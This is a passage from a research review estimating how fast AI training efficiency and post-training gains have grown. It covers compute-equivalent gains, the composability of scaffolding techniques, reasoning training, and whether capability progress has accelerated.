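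Without Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1 405B, Scher's weighted average drops to 44x and the median stays at 16x. The method is also sensitive to errors in the compute data, because it selects the models with the lowest compute. An early version gave about 200x a year, until Scher found mistakes in the entries for a few small models. After considering other research, Scher estimates 20x overall, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

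Ho and colleagues tried nearly the same method in an appendix to *Rosetta Stone*. They got a median of 10x, but considered it unreliable and preferred their equation. Scher rightly objects that the equation depends on a value of k based on only 12 models, but this shows that both estimates are weak, not that the higher one is right.

Rohin Shah, one of Ho's co-authors, raised better objections in the comments on Scher's post. Developers tune newer models more heavily for popular benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Reasoning models also get part of their score from inference compute, which a comparison of training compute ignores. Scher thinks the last point matters little for dangerous uses, because an attacker can spend far more than an answer costs. Shah nonetheless agreed that 3x is too low for catch-up. Scher predicted that by September 2026, matching a DeepSeek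 model from a year earlier would take 20 times less compute, and Shah predicted about 13 times less.

The table gives the main estimates as yearly factors. Some of the ranges are confidence intervals, while others show the spread across model families or thresholds.

| Estimate | Models | Factor a year | Range | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 | Excluded |
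| Ho and colleagues (2025), k from model families | 2023–2025 | 6 | 1–50 | Developers' own, including reasoning training |
| The same study, regression | 2023–2025 | 20 | 7–40 | As above |
| The same study, cheapest models | 2023–2025 | 10 | 2–400 | As above |
| Scher, median | 2023–2025 | 16 | 2–30,000 | Developers' own, at the highest reasoning setting |
| Scher, weighted average | 2023–2025 | 57 | 2–30,000 | As above |

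Dividing the 6x that includes post-training by the 2.7x that doesn't gives about 2.2x a year, but this isn't a reliable estimate of what post-training adds. The two studies cover different years and use different tests, and their ranges overlap almost entirely, so the ratio could reflect those differences or uncertainty in the estimates.

A comparison of two of Alibaba's Qwen models separates the stages a little better. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and took roughly a tenth of the training compute. If efficiency grew 3x a year, a tenfold saving would take about two years. The two base models had very close scores, but the finished newer model, with reasoning switched on, clearly outscored the finished older one. This suggests that most of the tenfold saving came before post-training, and that post-training then put the newer model ahead. However, this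 is only one pair of models, and the newer one's answers cost more because it writes so many more tokens.

### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

All the estimates so far treat efficiency as improving with time. Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the measured improvement came from growing compute. They retrained small models with and without the best-known innovations of the period and found that most saved very little compute.

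The large exception was the move from LSTMs to transformers. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9x to 29x as the target got harder (6.3x and 26x in the paper's first version), because its error falls faster with compute. In the fitted curves, the error above a floor of 1.9 is proportional to compute^-0.093 for the transformer and compute^-0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4.

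The second exception is a correction to how developers split compute between parameters and data. In an influential 2020 paper, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, the "Chinchilla" study found that data should grow as fast as parameters. The older advice wastes more compute the larger the model is, so the gain from correcting it grows with scale, though it is still less than 10x for most of the range of scales that developers have used.

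Together, these two changes account for about 90%, on a log scale, of the efficiency gains Gundlach and colleagues could trace between 2012 and 2023. Those gains total 3,360x, or about 2.1x a year, compared with the 22,000x they derive from the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues.

The extrapolation to frontier models is the weak point. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the curves had to be extended by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested the result by varying the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. The total ranges from 485x to 35,860x if the curves must match the measured results at 10^16 FLOP, and from 17x to 2.16 million x without that constraint. The two changes still account for most of the total in every case. However, there is little research on how to scale up LSTMs, and better tuning might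 have narrowed the gap between them and transformers.

If the argument is right, the growth rates of compute and efficiency aren't independent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the apparent gain in efficiency would have been much smaller without more FLOP. The argument also implies that slower compute growth would slow this kind of efficiency growth, and that a developer with a small, fixed budget should have seen little of it.

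Yet models with similar training compute kept improving after 2023. Ho and colleagues (2025) grouped models by compute and found that the best in each group gained a median of about 0.4 capability units a year, compared with 0.55 for the frontier as a whole. The data are noisy, with gains ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 across groups. Distillation, better data and post-training could explain these gains more easily than the transformer or the Chinchilla correction, which developers already had. Gundlach and colleagues tested none of those three, so it may be true both that new architectures helped mainly at scale and that much of the recent progress at fixed compute came from other sources.

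### Compute's share at the frontier

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) makes the strongest case for compute. It uses MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. A regression divides each model's score into four parts: its training compute, its release period (progress that all developers share), its developer, and a remainder specific to the model.

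One study attributes 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Shared progress was worth a factor of 7.5 between the first and last of the study's three periods. The midpoints of those two periods are about 20 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5x a year, close to the older estimates. In the same data, the compute of the best model grew by nearly 5,000x.

The result depends mainly on that last figure, which is doubtful as a measure of the industry's progress. At 5x a year, compute would take more than five years to grow 5,000-fold, but the data cover only two and a half. The comparison starts with Meta's Llama 2 70B, even though OpenAI had already released GPT-4 in March 2023, and ends with GPT-4.5. If compute had grown by 5x a year alongside shared progress of 3.5x a year, compute would account for only a little over half of their combined effect on a log scale. *Rosetta Stone*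 also implies a roughly even split, with better methods contributing about 0.30 of the 0.55 units the frontier gained each year.

The choice of GPT-4.5 as the endpoint matters even more for post-training. GPT-4.5 isn't a reasoning model, and it scores lower on the *Rosetta Stone* scale (2.09) than OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o1 (2.28). Scher notes that o1 has no good public compute estimate, which is presumably why it doesn't appear as the best model here. So this study of what drives frontier progress largely left out the models that post-training had changed most.

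The regression has no separate term for post-training, so its effects are spread over the other three parts. The part specific to each model is large. Among models by the same developer, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues mention fine-tuning and specialisation as possible reasons, but their data can't separate these from differences in pre-training.

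Below the frontier, their results look much more like Scher's. The smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% (after correcting for guessing) needed 50 times less compute at the end of the period than at the start. With small developers included, it needed about 8,000 times less. In a similar analysis of MATH's hardest problems, shared progress was 11x rather than 7.5x, and compute's share at the frontier was lower, at about three-quarters, perhaps because some developers had worked specifically on maths.

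### Better data

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most algorithmic progress might come from better data. That would help explain why Gundlach and colleagues found so little progress from architectures and training methods. Their total falls short of the 22,000x by a factor of about 6.5, and they name data selection as one possible reason.

There are few direct measurements of the effect of data. The DCLM paper claims a tenfold gain in training efficiency from its carefully filtered set of web text, but in the same study most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another. A tenfold gain over several years is substantial but far too small to explain a saving of 6x every year, let alone 16x.

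Besides filtering data, developers can add text written by other models. Ho and colleagues (2025) think that many recent models trained partly on such text, in amounts that developers don't disclose. Post-training makes models better at writing worked solutions and explanations, which can then go into the next model's pre-training data. Some of the benefit of post-training one model may therefore be counted as pre-training efficiency in its successor, even in a study that compares only base models.

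## How fast did post-training gains accumulate before reasoning models?

In March 2024, Lifland and colleagues published an early direct estimate of the rate, a CEG of about 10x a year. They were estimating how much a public or stolen model would gain from later techniques, to inform risk assessments by SaferAI, an AI safety organisation. They said the calculation contained a lot of guesswork and asked readers not to take the number too seriously.

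### From single techniques to a trend

Lifland and colleagues dated 19 techniques from May 2020 to October 2023, most of them from the survey by Davidson and colleagues, and sorted them into that survey's five categories. They then adjusted each CEG, which was based on the benchmarks in the papers, to reflect an "average task". Their rule of thumb used five kinds of test: question answering, common-sense reasoning, maths, coding and mixed benchmarks. A technique that helped with one kind would count for a fifth of its CEG, and one that helped with two would count for two-fifths. For example, they gave WebGPT's browser a CEG of 20 on question answering and entered it as 8, two-fifths of that.

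The next step was to discount for overlap within each category, using a guessed composability exponent for each technique. An exponent of 1 means the technique keeps its full gain when combined with earlier techniques, and 0 means it adds nothing. When two techniques are combined, the exponent applies to the smaller CEG. For example, putting a few solved examples in the prompt had a CEG of 26, and step-by-step prompting had a CEG of 3 with a composability of 0.5, so the prompting total became 26 × 3^0.5, or about 45.

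Finally, they sorted the category totals from largest (C0) to smallest (C4) and combined them:

total CEG = C0 × C1^M × C2^(M²) × C3^(M³) × C4^(M⁴)

M is a second composability constant, which they set at 0.6. With M at 0, only the largest category would count, and with M at 1 the categories would simply multiply. The final totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools, which gives

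169 × 161^0.6 × 45^0.36 × 44^0.216 × 16^0.13 ≈ 45,500

or about 10^4.7. Simple multiplication would have given about 860 million, or 10^8.9, so the discount for overlap removes more than four orders of magnitude. Most of what remains comes from data and solution choice. Scaffolding contributes a factor of only 2.3, and tools 1.4.

The table applies the same formula to their running totals at earlier dates.

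| Date | Prompting | Tools | Solution choice | Data | Scaffolding | Combined CEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 26 | – | – | – | – | 26 |
| December 2021 | 26 | 9 | 20 | – | – | 350 |
| March 2022 | 45 | 9 | 32 | 30 | – | 2,000 |
| July 2022 | 45 | 9 | 32 | 134 | 2 | 8,000 |
| December 2022 | 45 | 9 | 32 | 134 | 6 | 9,300 |
| May 2023 | 45 | 16 | 161 | 134 | 7 | 28,000 |
| October 2023 | 45 | 16 | 161 | 169 | 44 | 45,500 |

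A straight line through the full series, on a log scale, rises by one order of magnitude a year. Growth was uneven, with about 1.4 orders of magnitude in 2022 and 0.7 in the first ten months of 2023. The slope also depends heavily on M:

| M | Orders of magnitude a year | Factor a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 40 |

Lifland and colleagues considered all four values of M defensible. The low end of the resulting range of 4x to 40x is close to Anthropic's informal figure of 3x a year. But the range reflects only uncertainty about M, and every other input could be wrong too.

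### How well do techniques combine?

Lifland and colleagues had hardly any evidence for choosing M. They weighed arguments on both sides, tried a few combinations and picked a value that seemed roughly right. Their one direct observation came from HotpotQA, where ReAct, a scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and taking actions, had a CEG of about 4. The more elaborate LATS scaffold had a CEG of about 400, and the two together reached about 1,850, slightly more than the product of their separate gains. This surprised them because they had assumed that LATS mostly replaced ReAct.

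All three numbers depend on the same uncertain line through two points, so they are weaker evidence for a high M than they appear to be. On that line, the last 10 points gained from the combination correspond to a factor of almost 5, so a small error in the line's slope would change the CEGs a lot.

Data on AlphaCode suggest the opposite. Its developers added six techniques in turn to a model with 1 billion parameters. According to figures that Davidson and colleagues compiled, the share of programming problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two of the six techniques account for the whole rise. The figures still don't properly test composability, because they don't show what each technique would have added by itself.

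The benefit of combining techniques can vary too much between benchmarks for a single exponent to describe. Lifland and colleagues calculated that majority voting alone had a CEG of 1.7 on the GSM8K word problems. Adding it to Minerva's fine-tuning multiplied the CEG by only 1.2 on GSM8K, but by about 700 on MATH, where the CEGs were already implausibly high.

### Guesses and a gap in the table

Lifland and colleagues were inconsistent in adjusting the gains to an average task. The rule of thumb would have reduced the verifier's CEG from 26 to about 5, and that of process-based feedback from 8 to 1.6, because both figures came only from maths. They entered 20 and 5 instead. This could be reasonable, since developers can train verifiers for other subjects, but applying the rule to these two techniques would lower the final total from 45,500 to about 16,000.

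The value for InstructGPT involved even more judgement. Its gains ranged from none to more than 3,900, depending on the test, and 30 was chosen as "roughly fair".

The data category also jumps from 30 to 134 in July 2022 without explanation. The technique on that row, fine-tuning on coding puzzles that the model wrote for itself, has a composability of 0, so the total should have stayed at 30. The table may be missing a row for Minerva, which dates from 2022 and which Lifland and colleagues mention elsewhere in the write-up. This explanation is only a guess, although a technique with a CEG of 20 and a composability of 0.5 would turn 30 into 134. If the jump is a mistake, the final total falls to about 19,000 and the slope to about 0.8 orders of magnitude (7x) a year.

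They probably also missed many techniques, either because they didn't find them or because nobody could calculate a CEG for them. They expected this omission to roughly cancel the upward bias from rising compute use, but they had no data on the size of either effect.

### More compute per answer

The write-up's limit of 100 times the usual inference compute was supposed to apply even to the best combination of techniques, but two of the most important entries exceed it. The verifier takes about 200 times the usual compute, and LATS about 160 times. If these increases multiplied, an answer using both with step-by-step prompting would take 320,000 times the usual compute. Leaving out LATS and both kinds of verifier lowers the final total to about 8,300.

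Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that rising compute use biased their rate upwards. They also argued, reasonably, that a new method deserves some credit if it turns extra compute into better answers more efficiently than older methods could. Testing this requires giving the older method the same compute budget.

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It allowed each method up to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question, and used majority voting over independent attempts as the baseline. Reflexion, a scaffold in which the model criticises its previous attempt and tries again, generally did worse than majority voting. Lifland and colleagues had calculated a CEG of about 86 for Reflexion on HotpotQA before reducing it to 5 for the average task. On that benchmark, majority voting did about as well as the more complicated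 methods.

The one clear exception was Tree of Thoughts, which searches through partial solutions. It beat majority voting by a wide margin when GPT-4 played a number game called Game of 24, but did considerably worse than majority voting with GPT-3.5. So a scaffold may improve results beyond what repeated attempts achieve, provided the model is good enough at judging its own partial solutions.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) re-ran LATS, Reflexion and a third scaffold on the programming benchmark HumanEval. The simplest alternatives it tested called the model again, up to five times, whenever its program failed the example tests supplied with the problem. One version also made the output a little more random at each retry. Its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the best scaffold, and LATS cost over 50 times as much.

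These runs relied mainly on GPT-4, which already did well on HumanEval. The CEG of LATS came from GPT-3.5, which had much more room to improve, so these runs don't directly refute it. Kapoor and colleagues also think scaffolds could be more useful on harder programming tasks. But the size of the gain clearly depends on the baseline. The four published scores for plain GPT-4 that Lifland and colleagues averaged ranged from 67% to 87%. Reflexion's published score of 91% is 12 points above the average of 79%, but only 4 points above the highest of the four.

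*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) repeated the equal-budget comparison with confidence intervals and a correction for testing many methods. In 36 comparisons at the same number of generated tokens, no method did significantly better than majority voting, and in 10 the method did significantly worse. On the smallest model, Reflexion never triggered a retry, because the model marked all its answers correct. The test covered only maths problems and open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so it shows little about what a frontier model could do with the same methods.

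Weak scaffolds change the estimate of 10x a year less than one might expect, because the formula already discounts scaffolding heavily. Removing the whole category lowers the final total from 45,500 to about 25,000. Solution choice contributes much more, and it includes trained verifiers, which differ from a model that grades itself without training. Mirzaei cites evidence that a trained verifier can beat majority voting at 7 billion parameters. However, spending the verifier's large inference budget on plain repeated attempts would have produced some of the same gain.

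### What happens when the model stays the same

A stolen model's parameters stay fixed, but the 19 techniques came from papers that used many different models. The gain from the verifier was measured on GPT-3, the gain from step-by-step prompting on PaLM and newer models, and the gain from LATS on GPT-3.5. Nobody has shown that all of these techniques would have worked equally well on GPT-3. Researchers also tend to look for techniques that work on the latest and largest models, so a list of successful papers can keep growing even when an older model can't be improved much further.

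The trend also starts from a model with no post-training, but developers normally release a model after instruction tuning and other improvements. A stolen or downloaded model already includes those gains, so they don't show how much it will improve afterwards.

A week after the estimate came out, METR (2024) published an experiment that separates the two. METR ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks that included programming, fixing servers and finding information online. With the same simple scaffold, the base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, succeeded on 30%. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a reward model that chose among eight possible actions at each step. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

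METR found that OpenAI's post-training helped about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 with METR's best scaffold. Davidson and colleagues assume that GPT-4 took ten times as much training compute. On that assumption, a very rough CEG for OpenAI's 26-point gain (before rounding) is about 10x, and for METR's further 8 points it is 10^(8/26), or about 2x. METR's scaffolds roughly represented its progress over the previous year, which suggests that outside improvements to an already well-tuned model came more slowly than 10x a year.

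It is weak evidence, though. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's interface, left out many obvious techniques, and expected that substantial gains remained. The tasks weren't mainly about dangerous capabilities, where OpenAI may have done less tuning and left more room for improvement. The 26-point gain may also be too high. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and it had selected some tasks because a GPT-4 Turbo agent could do at least a few of them.

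The experiment also suggests that published techniques don't transfer easily. METR tried an existing implementation of ReAct, which Lifland and colleagues had listed as a 2x gain, and it did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold on the same model. METR couldn't use Reflexion or LATS because their papers assume an agent can submit several answers and get feedback on each, which these tasks didn't allow. Someone trying to misuse a model would often face the same restriction.

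Lifland and colleagues concluded that existing data were insufficient and that experiments were the obvious next step. They proposed running a set of benchmarks on fixed base models with different combinations of techniques. This would measure composability directly and let researchers forecast raw performance, which Lifland and colleagues preferred to CEG as a forecasting target. Testing every pair of their 19 techniques would take 171 combinations for each model and benchmark. They presented the write-up as context for experiments they were about to run, but they don't appear to have published any results.

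Post-training now takes fairly little labor and compute, at least for small models. *From Base to Reasoning Model*, the AI company Pluralis' account of its own project, describes how one researcher with a single computing node applied newer open recipes to the unchanged base model of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B in a matter of weeks.

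## How large was the gain from reasoning training, and how much of it came from longer thinking?

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, almost a year after the last technique that Lifland and colleagues counted. o1-preview and its successor, o1, did much better than earlier models on maths and science tests, with little extra training compute. But both also write far more before answering, so part of their gain comes from inference compute.

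### How reasoning training works

Reasoning training uses problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a maths problem with a known result or a programming task with tests. The model attempts each problem and writes out its own reasoning, so nobody has to write example solutions. Reinforcement learning then makes the chains of thought that led to correct answers more likely.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives the details for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. DeepSeek started from V3's base model and skipped supervised fine-tuning. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems. Simple rules rewarded an answer for being correct and for keeping the reasoning separate from the final result. DeepSeek then calculated each answer's "advantage", which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

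advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16 answers) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one has −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, but limits how much the model can change in one update.

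If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the base model must already be able to solve some problems, at least occasionally. DeepSeek thinks its base model could do this because it had seen so much maths and code in pre-training. This fits the view that post-training mostly draws out existing abilities, a view that *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also describes.

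Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as it started to check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek hadn't rewarded length. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the typical length jumped. Because the answers got longer during training, it's hard to say how much the training and the longer thinking each contributed to the gain.

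### An estimate of about 10x

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of reasoning training. They fitted a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) relating pre-training compute to benchmark score within a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They used the curve to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would need to match a reasoning model's score, then divided that by the training compute of the model that the reasoning model was probably built from.

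On a sigmoid, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor. If that factor were 3, a plain model scoring 50% would reach 75% with ten times the compute and 90% with 100 times. A reasoning version that scored 90% would then have a CEG of 100. A straight line through the 50% and 75% scores would give a CEG of only about 40, because it doesn't account for the extra compute each percentage point takes as scores approach 100%.

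Ho and Berg estimate that o1, at its high reasoning setting, has a CEG of about 9x relative to GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their estimates ranged from 1x to 100x across benchmarks and settings, with a central estimate of around 10x. This is a large gain, since training compute that grows 4 to 5x a year takes about a year and a half to increase tenfold. Ho and Berg suggest that it may exceed the gain from the Transformer, at least on these benchmarks. That comparison is doubtful because Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's gain grows with scale.

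The biggest uncertainty is which models share a base model. Ho and Berg treated the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the non-reasoning counterpart of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because Anthropic described 3.7 without extended thinking as an upgraded 3.5. If Anthropic also improved the pre-training, their estimate of the gain from reasoning includes gains from pre-training. Ho and Berg also compared GPT-4o with o3, but OpenAI may have built o3 on the newer GPT-4.1.

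DeepSeek's V3 and R1 do share a base, which should make them a better pair to compare. But DeepSeek trained V3 partly on outputs from an earlier version of R1, so V3 already had some of the benefit of reasoning training. There were also too few DeepSeek models to fit a good curve.

Another problem makes the estimates too low. The fitted curve treats gains from better pre-training methods as gains from compute, as some estimates of algorithmic progress do, so it understates how much compute a plain model would need to catch up. Because of this and the CEG's general weaknesses, 10x is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it applies to only a few maths and science benchmarks.

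### How much came from longer thinking?

Ho and Berg divided the gain in two using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lets users switch extended thinking on or off. They counted the improvement from 3.5 to 3.7 with thinking off as the effect of training, and the further improvement with thinking on as the effect of longer thinking. The two were roughly equal on a log scale, so a total gain of 10x would be about 3.2x from each.

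However, 3.7 writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 even with extended thinking off. Switching it on multiplies the length by another 10 to 20. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that most of the gain came from longer thinking. He compares the models at an equal number of tokens. To do this, he drew a line through 3.7's scores at different answer lengths and extended it to the length of 3.5's answers. Only the gap between that line and 3.5's actual score counts as the effect of training. This gives the following split, in percentage points:

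| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, a practice contest | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Much of the disagreement comes from those two to three times as many tokens, which Ho and Berg attribute to training and Ord attributes to thinking. On MATH, Ord's 28 points come from answers about 30 times as long, or roughly 19 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, doubling or tripling the length is worth 6 to 9 points. Moving those points over to training would give it 12 to 15 of the 34 points, or about 35 to 44%, which isn't far from an even split. (The units also differ, since Ho and Berg divide up a factor of compute and Ord divides up benchmark points.)

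Both calculations add the training first and the extra thinking second. The order matters because training lets the model make good use of a long chain of thought. A full comparison would also need Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score when it writes 30 times as much, which neither analysis includes. If the extra tokens did nothing for the older model, one could fairly credit training with all 34 points on MATH. Training's share is probably between the calculated figure and 34 points, since repeated attempts and majority voting also improve plain models.

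A commenter on *How Well Does RL Scale?* makes a related objection, that reinforcement learning can raise the score at which a model stops improving with longer thinking. Ord agrees that training makes the longer thinking possible, but replies that users must pay for the thinking every time, whereas the developer pays for training once. His split is therefore more useful for working out what a capability costs to use, while the combined gain matters more for judging what a model could do for someone willing to pay.

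The split also depends on how many tokens the tester allows. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes an open model that reasons about images. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, it scored 68.9% without thinking. With thinking, its score depended on the maximum length:

| Token limit | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 61.6% |
| 2,000 | 67.7% |
| 4,000 | 72.3% |
| 8,000 | 75.2% |
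| 16,000 | 76.0% |

So on the same model and benchmark, thinking changed the score by anywhere from minus 7 to plus 7 points. A tight limit presumably cuts off the reasoning before it reaches an answer. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) likewise reports that one unchanged model scored higher on maths, coding and science tests as its thinking budget increased.

Later models may also soon need far fewer tokens for the same result. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs. But it reports that scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, took o4-mini about 43 million tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 only about 5 million in December. After adjusting for the higher price of GPT-5.2's tokens, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. GPT-5.2 also differs from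 o4-mini in other ways, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of better reasoning training alone.

### Where reasoning helped little

Ho and Berg also compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on all the benchmarks that Epoch tracks. Scores barely rose on about 10% of the benchmarks, but rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. The benchmarks with almost no gain included a creative writing test and GeoBench, in which a model guesses a photograph's location. OpenAI reportedly found minimal improvement in personal writing and editing with o1-preview.

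Neither the difficulty of checking answers automatically nor the use of images reliably predicts the results. These tasks are harder to check than maths, and the ones with photographs also require understanding images. But reasoning models did notably better on another benchmark that uses images, and several beat GPT-4.5 on a test of creative, open-ended answers.

DeepSeek's intermediate versions show the effect of one stage of training more directly. During the first round of reasoning-focused reinforcement learning for R1, the AIME 2024 score rose from 59.0 to 74.0. The score on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, barely moved (71.7 to 72.0), and the score on ArenaHard, which estimates how people would rate an answer, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. On software engineering, *DeepSeek-R1* reports no huge improvement over V3. DeepSeek says this is because checking each attempt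 took so long that it did little reinforcement learning on such tasks. A small gain can therefore mean that the developer had done little training on the task, rather than that the method fails there.

The 10% figure probably understates the share of real tasks that gained little. Benchmark designers prefer questions with clear answers that are easy to check, and those questions also suit reasoning training. Benchmarks rarely include tasks such as writing a good memo or negotiating with a supplier.

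### A single jump or a faster trend?

If reasoning training brought a one-time gain, progress should have jumped and then returned to its old pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this on four measures of capability. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The second is METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The third combines results from several maths benchmarks, and the fourth uses results from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

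Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and checked how well they predicted the later part, mainly over the following six months. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best on every measure except WeirdML. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. However, several curves that bend steadily upwards also predicted well.

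In an update using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that ECI scores rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the fitted line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. If the non-reasoning trend had continued to June 2026, the gap would have grown to about 18 points. The initial 4.7 points would account for about a quarter of that gap, and the faster trend for the rest.

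The same data allow a rough check against individual pairs of models:

| Plain model | Reasoning model | ECI scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | o1 | 129.4 → 142.7 | 13.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 134.3 → 141.8 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 133.1 → 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 139.0 → 144.8 | 5.7 |
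| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 135.2 → 136.2 | 1.0 |

The gains are uneven, and the individual scores are uncertain by several points. The largest gain is from GPT-4o to o1, but this is one of the pairs for which outsiders have to guess whether both models share the same base model.

At first glance, the speedup seems to predate reasoning models. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that ECI growth rose from about 8 to 15 points a year, most likely in April 2024. The 90% interval for that date ends in August 2024, before o1-preview came out. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* similarly dates the change in METR's series to around February or March 2024 and notes that several models without a long chain of thought lie on the faster trend.

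The method may explain much of this. Epoch's earlier analysis required the two lines to meet, so it couldn't represent a sudden jump. If scores jump in September and then rise faster, the best-fitting connected line must start bending months earlier. If extended backwards, the two lines in Epoch's newer analysis cross in about February 2024, before any reasoning model existed. So an estimated break in spring 2024 is compatible with a real change that September. Separate lines for models with and without a chain of thought also fit METR's data well.

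That still doesn't show that reasoning training caused the whole acceleration. Epoch AI points out that three things changed within a few months: developers used more reinforcement learning in post-training, models began writing out reasoning tokens, and companies let them use more inference compute. Commenters on the METR trend suggest that developers may have been cleaning their data better, or using reinforcement learning on programming tasks before they released models with long chains of thought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, was unusually good at programming for a model without a long chain of thought.

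The frontier also no longer has a comparison group. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by October 2025, all major general-purpose models had undergone reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. Epoch's trend line for non-reasoning models ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so later reasoning models can only be compared with an extrapolation of that line. Anything else that sped up progress in 2025 or 2026 would show up as part of the reasoning trend.

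Epoch found that progress accelerated on three measures, which lean heavily towards maths and programming, but found no acceleration on WeirdML. The WeirdML result gives some reason to link the acceleration to what developers trained for. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

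The faster trend might not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. On the ECI, the best models were still close to the faster trend in June 2026.

Progress can also accelerate again for reasons other than the introduction of reasoning. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and reported in November 2026 that scores on the company's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, though it considers this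 figure very uncertain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful before the report was made public, so outsiders can't easily check how much of the gain came from post-training.

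## How fast is reinforcement-learning compute growing, and what does it buy?

Post-training gains can grow because researchers find better techniques or because developers use more compute on existing ones. The first reasoning models gained mainly from a better technique. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* points out that OpenAI didn't need much more training compute to make o1. OpenAI then used about ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o1's successor, o3.

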